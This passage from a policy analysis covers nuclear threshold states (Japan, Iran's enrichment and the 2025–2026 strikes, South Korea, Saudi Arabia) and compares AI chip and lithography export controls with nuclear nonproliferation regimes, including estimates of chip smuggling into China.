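Breakout time in the usual sense is therefore no longer a meaningful measure for Japan, which already has far more fissile material than a first bomb requires. Levite and Dalton think Japan could probably develop nuclear weapons within months, which it would spend on the other parts of the work. Delivery may be the part closest to ready, since Ford notes that Japan is developing longer-range strike systems. Fuhrmann thinks the familiar remark that Japan is a screwdriver's turn from a bomb is an exaggeration.

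Japan is a party to the NPT and accepts full-scope safeguards, which should reveal any diversion of its plutonium but cannot show what the government would do with the material if Japan left the treaty.

Whether Japan counts as latent, hedging or at the threshold depends on which evidence about its intentions one accepts. Whitlark and Mehta describe its present aims as purely civilian, and Levite and Dalton see little public evidence of active plans for a weapon. That fits latency in their narrow sense. But Fuhrmann quotes two former defence ministers who valued the capability as a deterrent, one of whom called it "a tacit nuclear deterrent". An unnamed defence ministry official said he thought Japan would begin building nuclear weapons if a North Korean missile hit the country, even a non-nuclear one. If these remarks reflect policy, Japan has been hedging. However, they may only show how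 some officials explain a programme that Japan built for energy, and they do not establish that it has a plan to make a warhead.

Japan's policy has been to follow three non-nuclear principles, which are not to possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them onto its territory. In 2025 the prime minister announced that her government would reassess these principles, and met opposition at home. The review was still under way in July 2026, according to Levite and Dalton. They attribute Japan's restraint partly to a long-standing public aversion to nuclear weapons and partly to American protection. Growing doubts about that protection could strengthen the case for a weapons option, although reviewing the principles is not a decision to build weapons.

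Ford would rather Japan had latent nuclear capability than none, because it might make China more cautious. He would prefer that Japan not build a bomb, but would accept one if the alternative were Chinese domination of East Asia. Other governments in the region may rank these outcomes differently.

The United States has not given South Korea the permission it gave Japan in 1988. South Korean politicians and some former officials now openly call for latency as a step towards being able to build weapons, which makes it harder for their government to present its interest in enrichment as purely civilian.

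## What can be done once a state already holds the capability?

Once a state has learned to make centrifuges, suppliers can't take that skill away by refusing to sell to it. Iran got its first centrifuge designs and parts from the Khan network, then opened workshops in Tehran, Karaj and Isfahan that made rotors and other components. By June 2025 it had installed more than 20,000 centrifuges at three plants, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

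Export denial can still slow a state that wants to expand its enrichment programme. Levite and Dalton note that centrifuge builders need special materials, such as carbon fibre or maraging steel (a very strong alloy), and that moving from a pilot plant to near-industrial scale is difficult and expensive. To deal with the machines and uranium a state already has, other governments have to negotiate limits, send inspectors, impose sanctions, use sabotage or bombs, or give the state a reason to stop where it is. They have tried nearly all of these measures on Iran.

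### The limits of 2015

In April 2006 Iran announced that it had enriched uranium to about 3.5% in a cascade of 164 centrifuges. It reached 20% in 2010, and by 2015 it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges. On 14 July 2015 it accepted the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), an agreement with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The JCPOA limited Iran to enriching with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges for ten years. For fifteen years, Iran could not enrich uranium above 3.67% or keep more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at that level. A 300 kg stock would contain about 7.4 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of a significant quantity. Iran also agreed not to enrich for fifteen years at Fordow, its plant inside a mountain.

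By the earlier calculation, 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges would have needed roughly 13 to 16 months to enrich enough natural uranium for a first bomb. Starting from the permitted stock instead would have cut this to about 10 to 13 months, close to the American government's estimate of at least a year. Reinstalling stored centrifuges would have shortened the time, and start-up problems would have lengthened it.

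The agreement also created a procurement channel for goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's two lists. Before a company could sell these goods to Iran, its government had to submit the sale to a working group of the agreement's parties, and the UN Security Council then decided whether to approve it. Iran had to let the IAEA check how it used trigger-list goods and let the exporting state check how it used dual-use goods. Buying listed goods outside the channel was itself a violation, so a government that discovered such a purchase did not have to prove that the goods were meant for weapons.

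Import controls were not enough because Iran could make centrifuges itself, so the IAEA also continuously monitored the equipment that made rotor tubes and bellows, two critical centrifuge parts.

| Period | Centrifuges | Highest enrichment | Estimated breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the JCPOA | About 19,000 installed | 20%, until early 2014 | 2 to 3 months (Obama administration) |
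| January 2016 to mid-2019 | 5,060 enriching | 3.67% | At least a year (Obama administration) |
| 2023 to June 2025 | Over 20,000 installed by the end | 60% | About 12 days (US Defense Department, 2023) |
| Late 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | No reliable basis for an estimate |

The United States left the JCPOA on 8 May 2018. Iran began to abandon its commitments a year later and stopped implementing them altogether on 23 February 2021. The agreement had held breakout time at about a year for a little over three years. Critics had rightly objected that the main limits would expire and that Iran could continue some work on better centrifuges, but the agreement broke down before any of the main limits on enrichment expired.

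### Sanctions and sabotage

Sanctions probably helped bring Iran to the negotiations that produced the JCPOA, when other governments were offering to lift them in return for limits on its nuclear activities. The sanctions that the United States reimposed in 2018 did not stop enrichment. By June 2025 Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, nearly fifty times what the agreement had allowed.

European governments used the JCPOA's "snapback" procedure to restore UN sanctions on Iran in September 2025. The sanctions freeze Iranian assets abroad, halt arms deals and penalise missile development, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. The governments wanted Iran to hold direct talks with the United States, cooperate fully with inspectors and account for its near-weapons-grade uranium. Iran instead stopped carrying out an inspection arrangement it had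 signed in Cairo earlier that month.

Sabotage caused shorter delays. The Stuxnet worm may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, but Iran replaced them within months. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power there, and within days Iran began enriching to 60% for the first time. A few months earlier, after the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh was killed, Iran's parliament had passed a law requiring enrichment to 20% and threatening to limit inspections. Iran also wanted relief from sanctions, so the timing doesn't prove that the attacks caused either step, but it suggests that they gave Iranian advocates of escalation an opportunity.

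### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA concluded from satellite images that the attacks had extensively damaged the main plant at Natanz and destroyed the above-ground part of the pilot plant beside it. It expected "very significant damage" at Fordow. The attacks also hit all three centrifuge workshops.

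The US Defense Department said in July 2025 that the strikes had set the programme back by one to two years. A leaked early assessment by its own intelligence agency had put the delay at a few months. The actual delay depends largely on what happened to the uranium.

An attack can destroy almost all of a country's centrifuges and still leave a usable route to a weapon. The IAEA estimated that just before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which would be enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. By the figures used earlier for enriching from 60% to 90%, a hundred advanced centrifuges could process the whole stock in about a year. That is 0.5% of the number Iran had installed, and inspectors have not monitored its centrifuge production since February 2021.

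Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60% in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency told Iran in February 2026 that satellite images showed regular vehicle activity around the entrance. The agency could not tell what the vehicles were doing. Iran had also announced a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the attacks began before they could, and the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is.

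The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The IAEA saw new damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy-water plant at Khondab. Shafaq News, citing Reuters, reported that three months into the war the agency's overall assessment of the nuclear programme had not changed much. Intense fighting wound down in April, but by mid-November talks on limiting Iran's nuclear work had "never got off the ground", according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

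The IAEA's report of 13 November 2026 gives no location for the 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium or for another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. The agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of this material, but it did not find that Iran had. In June, Grossi had described a "widespread impression" that the highly enriched uranium was still where it had been before the first attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

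Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily. They returned to several undamaged sites that autumn. But in the months after the second war began, they visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in June and September 2026. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council, the first referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

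The attacks reduced Iran's known capacity to enrich uranium, but they also removed most of the early warning that inspections had given outsiders. Without inspectors, nobody can be sure how much longer the attacks will delay Iran, or whether the delay has already ended.

### Did force strengthen the case for a weapon?

Levite and Dalton find that governments tend to put off decisions about threshold states, and that they avoid force partly because a successful strike may only delay a bomb while making the target more determined to build one. The usual precedent is Iraq, which turned to secret enrichment after Israel attacked its Osirak reactor in 1981. In 2012 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly set 20% enrichment as a red line for Iran, but Israel did not attack until 2025, four years after Iran reached 60%.

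Iranian leaders now have an obvious argument for building a nuclear weapon, because their country was attacked twice after stopping short of one, while North Korea has not been attacked since it built its own. Members of Iran's parliament want to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Iran has also told the IAEA that it cannot discuss restarting inspections while the American president threatens further strikes.

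The attacks gave Iran a stronger argument for building a bomb, but they also made a weapons programme more dangerous to attempt, since Iran's adversaries have shown that they will strike. Public evidence so far shows that the attacks hardened Iran's position on inspection, but not what its leaders have decided about a weapon. Iranian officials say they will keep their nuclear gains but go no further, though they would have reason to say this even if they planned to build a bomb. Other governments might conclude from Iran's experience that approaching the threshold is too risky, or that they should cross it quickly.

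### South Korea's two requests

The United States has to decide how much to permit South Korea, an ally. In a November 2025 joint fact sheet, it approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered attack submarines. It also supported a process that could lead to civilian enrichment and reprocessing there, according to The Straits Times' *US, South Korea discuss nuclear cooperation in security talks*. The first talks took place on 2 and 3 June 2026.

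South Korea treats its request for enrichment and reprocessing separately from its request for submarine fuel. It describes enrichment and reprocessing as "purely for civilian and commercial purposes" and wants to revise its existing nuclear agreement with the United States to allow them. That agreement runs until 2035. It requires American consent for enrichment below 20% and prohibits reprocessing, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea, US agree to accelerate nuclear cooperation discussions*. For submarine fuel, South Korea wants a separate military agreement under Section 91 of the US Atomic Energy Act, and cites the US and British arrangement to help Australia acquire submarines.

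On 6 November 2026 South Korea's arms procurement agency approved a strategy to start its nuclear submarine project in 2027 and deploy the first boat in the late 2030s. The United States had not yet agreed to supply the fuel. *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval* (Bahk, 2026) quotes a former vice defence minister who expects more constraints now that Democrats have won both chambers of Congress.

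South Korea plans to use low-enriched uranium in the submarines, which could not be used directly in a bomb. An enrichment plant would matter more because it would give the country a route to fissile material that it has never had. Eliot Kang, a former US assistant secretary of state, warned that talk of nuclear arms could complicate the negotiations (Lee, 2026, *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*).

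### Saudi Arabia's agreement

On 22 July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a 30-year agreement on civil nuclear cooperation. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) renounced enrichment and reprocessing when it signed a similar agreement in 2009, but Saudi Arabia did not, as Cyprus Mail's *US says it reaches nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026) notes. The Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that "if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, we will follow suit as soon as possible".

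The U.S.-Saudi nuclear agreement offers Saudi Arabia a path to enriching uranium up to 20%, possibly with American technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). The two governments must first finish a two-year study of whether enrichment there would be commercially viable. Making a first bomb from 20% enriched uranium takes less than a tenth of the separative work needed to make one from natural uranium. WKNO's *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026) reported that the United States has no obligation to transfer the technology, according to an administration memo seen by NPR.

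Critics object most to the inspection terms. Saudi Arabia does not have to adopt the additional protocol, which would give the IAEA wider access to information and sites. A bilateral safeguards agreement takes its place, but the Arms Control Association thinks it covers only sites where the two countries work together. Two side letters remain classified.

The argument for the deal is that Saudi Arabia could otherwise buy from China or Russia, which might impose fewer conditions. American companies would then be absent from the programme, and the United States would have less influence over it. Critics of export denial made the same argument about India and Argentina, and it has some force. It would be stronger if the agreement gave inspectors access to whatever Saudi Arabia builds on its own. Matthew Bunn, a proliferation specialist at Harvard, thinks Iran will be less willing to accept intrusive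 inspections if Saudi Arabia does not have to.

In early December, *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, forecast that the agreement would take effect later that month. President Trump has said that cooperation also depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, but the agreement contains no such condition.

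### Poland and Finland

Poland and Finland are much further from a weapon, since neither has an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, has said his country should pursue a security strategy "based on nuclear potential". In June 2026 Finland's parliament removed a categorical ban on nuclear weapons from its nuclear energy law. Levite and Dalton mention both as signs that American allies are worried about losing American protection. Both countries belong to NATO, so these steps may concern allied weapons more than national ones. For governments in this position, a credible security guarantee would address that worry directly, and export controls would not.

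### Rules for threshold states

Levite and Dalton think a ban on threshold status would be politically, legally and technically infeasible. They would rather make it more transparent and more burdensome to maintain. Under their proposals, a state with significant fissile-material activities would have to show a commercial need for them. Enrichment above 20% and plutonium separation would come under special transparency rules, with agreed limits on stocks. Governments could also agree to phase out work with few peaceful uses, such as turning fissile material into metal.

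Other proposals deal with what inspectors can't currently examine. A standing body under the Security Council could investigate suspected warhead work. The IAEA could adopt a formal procedure for states that withdraw submarine fuel from safeguards, which would apply to Brazil and perhaps South Korea. Exporters would report to the IAEA if a customer handled their products in unusual ways.

One objection to tolerating threshold status is that it rewards states for reaching it. If a state can enrich close to weapons grade and then win sanctions relief or a security guarantee for stopping, others have a reason to try the same. Levite and Dalton acknowledge this danger. They want states that offer extra reassurance to get better access to nuclear technology, and states with no enrichment or reprocessing to get the easiest terms, so a state would gain most by never approaching the threshold.

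That answers the objection only if suppliers keep to the scheme, but at present they compete for customers. Non-nuclear states would also resist new restrictions while the nuclear powers are expanding their arsenals. The United States is already loosening restrictions in the Gulf, where Saudi Arabia refused to renounce enrichment and got better terms than the UAE, which had agreed to renounce it. The UAE's 2009 agreement entitles it to ask for new terms if the United States gives a neighbour a better deal.

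## Which parts of the AI supply chain resemble fissile material?

Suppliers can no longer withhold basic centrifuges from a state like Iran, which makes its own. The United States was in a stronger position when it began restricting AI chips, because a few companies in America, Taiwan and allied countries made the best chips and the machines that print them. An advanced AI model needs thousands of these chips, much as a bomb needs fissile material, and only a very specialised factory can produce them. In this comparison, chips correspond to plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU), and chipmaking machines to centrifuges.

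### From lithography machine to data centre

An AI chip begins as a design, and the American company Nvidia dominates this step. Nvidia owns no chip factories, or fabs, and relies mainly on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material. Other machines then etch the pattern into the wafer and add new layers of material. The fab repeats this cycle dozens of times. The Dutch company ASML leads in lithography. Much of the other equipment comes from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

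The processor also needs memory that supplies data fast enough to keep it busy. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips mounted right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it.

Manufacturers then install the finished chips in servers, and data-centre operators link thousands of servers so that they can work on a single model. Many companies assemble servers, and cloud providers, AI developers and governments run data centres worldwide. A government that wants to control supply therefore deals with far fewer companies at the start of the chain than at the end.

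### Why EUV is the narrowest step

Chipmakers use two main kinds of advanced lithography, deep ultraviolet (DUV) and extreme ultraviolet (EUV). Light of a shorter wavelength prints finer patterns. For lines printed in one exposure, the smallest width is roughly

width = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k depends on the manufacturing process and can't fall below 0.25. The best DUV machines use light of 193 nanometres (nm) and put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. A standard EUV machine uses light of 13.5 nm with an aperture of 0.33. If k is 0.3 for both, the DUV machine prints lines about 43 nm wide and the EUV machine about 12 nm.

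EUV light is hard to produce and handle. ASML's machines fire a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second. Air and glass absorb the light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off extremely precise mirrors. ASML spent about two decades developing the technology with specialised suppliers, and no other company sells an EUV machine. The DUV market is less concentrated, since Nikon in Japan also sells immersion machines, the water-based type.

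A chipmaker without EUV can split a fine pattern into several coarser ones and expose the wafer several times on a DUV machine. Each extra exposure adds cost and another chance of misalignment. According to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, industry insiders think only about 40% of the chips made this way in China are usable, against the usual 80%, so a fab would need twice as many wafers for the same number of working chips. EUV is a chokepoint for making the best chips cheaply and in large numbers, but a state can make some AI chips without it. Refusing to sell reprocessing plants had a similar weakness, because Pakistan could turn to centrifuges.

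### The controls of 2019 to 2025

Controls on chipmaking machines came before those on AI chips. In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government stopped ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute (IO+, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026). Chinese chipmakers bought DUV machines instead.

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export licensing agency in the US Commerce Department, issued the first broad rule on AI chip exports. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes the rule as covering advanced chips, computers that contain them and certain chipmaking equipment. The rule also restricted other goods if the buyer would use them in a supercomputer or to make advanced chips. Governments had developed this catch-all method for nuclear goods.

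The 2022 rule defined a controlled chip partly by how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but much the same processing power. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and relied mainly on "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, well above the main threshold of 4,800. The 2023 rule also required licences for many more countries, to make it harder for China to buy chips through third parties.

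The United States needed its allies to restrict machines too. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Dutch government extended its controls to the most advanced DUV machines that September. A year later, the Dutch government took over from the United States the licensing of two older immersion models, according to Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter that cites ASML's disclosures.

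In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added export controls on 24 types of manufacturing equipment and three types of software, according to the law firm Thompson Hine. BIS also announced new controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and new "foreign direct product" rules, which apply American law to certain goods made abroad with American technology (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) reports that Japan and the Netherlands received exemptions for chipmaking tools, and that the United States expected them to announce their own related controls in return.

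The most ambitious American rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, never took effect in practice. The outgoing Biden administration published it in January 2025. It would have sorted all countries into tiers with different access to chips. It also put export controls on the weights (trained parameters) of some advanced models, though not on open weights. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) dates the formal repeal of most of it, including the control on weights, to November 2026.

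### The H20 and H200 decisions

Nvidia had designed another chip for China, the H20, to stay under the 2023 threshold. In April 2025 the Trump administration told the company that it needed a licence to sell even this chip, but the administration reversed course in July. Nvidia then agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

According to JD Supra, President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China in exchange for a 25% fee. The H200 has more than six times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. Officials now review applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes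 a second.

The exporter must certify that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and that shipments of the product to China will be no more than half of those to American users. An independent American laboratory must test samples, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines have no comparable limit on volume. Governments applying them consider whether a sale could contribute to a weapon, whereas the chip rule also protects an American lead in computing power.

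Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, citing Reuters, reports that the United States approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing restricted H200 imports to encourage the use of domestic processors. It says about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. In November it announced that it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason. The sales had made up about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

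### What China can and cannot buy in December 2026

| Item | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips | The United States bars sales |
| H200 and similar chips | The United States licenses sales case by case; Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| High-bandwidth memory | US export controls since December 2024 |
| EUV machines | The Netherlands has barred sales since 2019 |
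| The most advanced DUV machines | Dutch controls since 2023 |
| Most other DUV machines | Sales continue |
| Servicing of machines in advanced Chinese fabs | American firms may not do it; ASML and Tokyo Electron may |
| Model weights | No specific US control since the repeal of the diffusion rule |

The restrictions also reach beyond China. Before November 2026, exporters needed licences to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November added five countries and covered large-scale remote use by Chinese companies.

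Congress may soon tighten these controls. In early December the leaders of both chambers and the relevant committees agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Chip Security Act would require a way of tracking exported chips. The third and most disputed, the MATCH Act, concerns chipmaking machines. None of the three was law at that point.

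The MATCH Act would end sales of most of the DUV machines that China can still buy. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days under the Senate's version, or 240 under the House's, to adopt equivalent controls. After that, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies. The original text banned those companies from servicing restricted machines already in China. Legislators have softened the ban, so ASML would need American permission to service them.

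Servicing gives the seller influence after delivery. Centrifuges keep running after a foreign supplier ends its support, but a lithography machine needs spare parts, software updates and skilled maintenance. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that Chinese fabs have 340 or more DUV machines, over twice the total in late 2023, so a ban on new sales alone would leave those fabs with a large stock. Opponents of the bill reply that Chinese firms might take unserviced machines apart and copy them. They also point out that DUV machines make ordinary chips for cars and household electronics, and that ASML earned 19% of its revenue in China in the first nine months of 2026, which helps pay for its research.

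ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* stresses that no later administration could undo the act's controls on its own. Congress restricted officials in the same way with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, leaving them less room to bargain with India. The MATCH Act would pressure allied suppliers, and lithography controls can't work without their cooperation.

### How chips and machines compare with fissile material

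A good chokepoint has few suppliers and no easy substitute, and outsiders can see who holds the goods. Chipmaking machines meet these criteria better than chips do.

| | Fissile material | Lithography machines | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | None in a weapon, though a state can use plutonium or HEU | For EUV, repeated exposure on DUV machines; no good substitute for DUV at this scale | Older chips in larger numbers, rented chips, more efficient software |
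| Suppliers | At least 15 states can enrich uranium; few sell complete plants | ASML alone for EUV; ASML and Nikon for immersion DUV | Several designers, led by Nvidia; TSMC makes most of the best chips |
| Visibility | Inspectors can weigh it, but a small centrifuge plant is easy to hide | Large, few in number and dependent on service | Single chips are easy to hide; a large data centre is not |
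| Ageing | Keeps for decades | Useful for many years with maintenance | Outclassed within a few years |
| Civilian demand | Small for HEU and separated plutonium | Very large, especially for DUV | Very large, and most buyers are commercial |
| Quantity that marks a weapon | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in HEU | None | None |

The last row shows the most serious difference. An inspector who cannot account for 8 kg of plutonium knows that one bomb's worth may be missing. No number of missing chips has a comparable meaning, because companies sell AI chips by the million, newer chips do more work, and the same amount of computing achieves more as software improves. A task that needs 10,000 chips today would need only 2,500 if the next generation were twice as fast and better software halved the computing required.

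Regulators still have to set thresholds, but they change them. In 2023, the US was likely to refuse a licence to export a chip to China if its TPP was 4,800 or more. By January 2026, a chip with a TPP just under 21,000 could qualify for one. The November 2026 rule sets a threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. The threshold applies only to the computing power that a data centre provides to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Passing it triggers a licence requirement, but doesn't mean those customers have acquired the means to do any particular harm.

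AI chips become outdated, which helps their suppliers. A developer with chips from several years ago has to keep buying to stay competitive, whereas highly enriched uranium from the 1980s could still go into a bomb. In this respect AI chips are more like reactor fuel, which gives a supplier influence for as long as the customer has no other source.

### The dispute over the nuclear model

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that an export cartel works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. Computing power is the closest equivalent in AI, but smugglers have moved advanced chips to China on a large scale, and Chinese companies may eventually match the foreign ones. The article also argues that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees. It accepts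 that export controls can delay the spread of a general-purpose technology but considers them unlikely to stop it.

In *AI and the A-bomb*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) grant that bombs and advanced models both depend on finite physical inputs, but they put more weight on how the technologies spread. Moving a reactor or a set of centrifuges across a border is hard to hide, but once a developer publishes a model, anyone can copy it and cheaply remove its safeguards. AI development is also spread across private companies, which built 51 notable models in 2023, while governments built two.

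Both articles make nuclear control look tidier than it has been. Klyman and Piliero draw a sharp line between civil and military nuclear work, and describe weapons-grade enrichment and reprocessing as having no peaceful purpose. But the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make highly enriched uranium, and Japan reprocesses spent fuel for its civil programme. The value of nuclear technology isn't purely binary either, since states have bargained with latent capability for decades. Smuggling is not a decisive objection on its own, because nuclear controls may have slowed other programmes even though the Khan network got around them. The objection about copying is much stronger, because a copied model is ready to run on suitable chips, whereas someone who steals a centrifuge design still has years of industrial work to do.

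The best-known case for controlling computing power is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). It compares chips with the other ingredients of AI, which are data, algorithms and trained models, and doesn't depend on a close likeness to uranium. Governments can detect large concentrations of chips, exclude people from using them and count them, and a few companies control their production. Data and algorithms lack these advantages because people can copy them endlessly. Sastry, Heim and colleagues also warn that control over chips may weaken as hardware and algorithms improve, and that careless controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power.

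Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) follow the nuclear model more closely in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They want governments to track high-end chips and keep them from terrorists and rogue states, as governments try to do with fissile material. They do not expect these controls to restrain China. For that they rely on deterrence, including the threat to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance through AI.

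Much of the disagreement comes from these different aims. A terrorist group would struggle to collect thousands of chips and run them unnoticed, so even imperfect controls could stop it from training an advanced model. They would not stop it from downloading one. Keeping a large industrial state several years behind is far harder. Klyman and Piliero accept that governments can limit who builds the most advanced models, so their position is closer to Sastry and Heim's than the debate over the analogy suggests.

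### A coalition closer to CoCom than to the Nuclear Suppliers Group

The Nuclear Suppliers Group includes China and Russia, its guidelines don't name a target country, and a buyer can usually qualify by accepting full-scope safeguards. The governments that restrict chip technology have no common body or public list of their own, and rely on national laws and bilateral deals. Their main target is China, which can't regain access to EUV machines by opening its fabs to inspectors.

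In these respects they are more like CoCom, the Cold War committee that France did not want the nuclear suppliers to imitate. The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan ran CoCom from 1949 to 1994 as an informal "gentlemen's agreement". Their officials met in Paris to agree on lists of technology to withhold from the Soviet bloc, including computers, telecommunications equipment and metalworking machinery.

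CoCom's effect is as hard to measure as that of nuclear controls. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study in the *Texas National Security Review*, cites a Pentagon official's 1978 estimate that electronics controls had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. Soon afterwards, the CIA found that weak enforcement had helped the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. The study argues that the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because its economy made poor use of the technology it did obtain. Chinese companies are much better at using such technology, so the same leaks would help China more.

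CoCom's lists also grew. In 1976 a Pentagon report argued for controlling the knowledge needed to design and make advanced products, which brought far more civilian technology under suspicion. American chip controls have widened similarly. They first applied to particular companies, then were extended to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in 2022, high-bandwidth memory in 2024 and remote access in 2026.

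Companies in allied countries broke CoCom's rules even when the allies agreed about the threat. In the 1980s, Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union milling machines of the kind it needed to make quieter submarine propellers. *Hard Then, Harder Now* predicts more friction over China, because America's allies trade heavily with China and feel less threatened by it than they did by the Soviet Union. The chip coalition has one advantage CoCom lacked, because a single company makes every EUV machine. But the Dutch government licenses that company's exports and is now asking the United States to drop the MATCH Act.

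CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, could not easily take over. Each of its 42 participating countries decides its own exports, and one of them, Russia, has obstructed updates to the control lists.

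## Can end-use checks stop AI chip smuggling and remote use?

Export controls on AI chips depend on what happens after the sale. A chip may pass through several owners before one of them sends it to China, or it may stay in a Malaysian data centre while a Chinese customer uses it over the internet. An end-use check might reveal that a chip has gone missing, but is much less likely to reveal who is renting one.

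### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had moved chips into China with the combined computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s (median, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million). The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's total.

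Epoch estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. For the export side, it added up publicly alleged cases of diverted or missing chips, totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. Epoch's central guess, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that 25% of diversion is detected, with a range of 10 to 80%. Each chip in a genuine case therefore represents four smuggled chips at a 25% detection rate, ten at 10%, and 1.25 at 80%.

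For the Chinese side, Epoch multiplied the number of grey-market sellers by the number of chips each handles. For 2024, it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each moving about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a broker.

| Epoch's method | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion from exporters | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
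| Resale inside China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined range is narrower because Epoch averaged random draws from the two models, so an error in one can offset an error in the other. This works best if the errors are unrelated, but both models rely on investigative journalism, so the real uncertainty may be somewhat wider.

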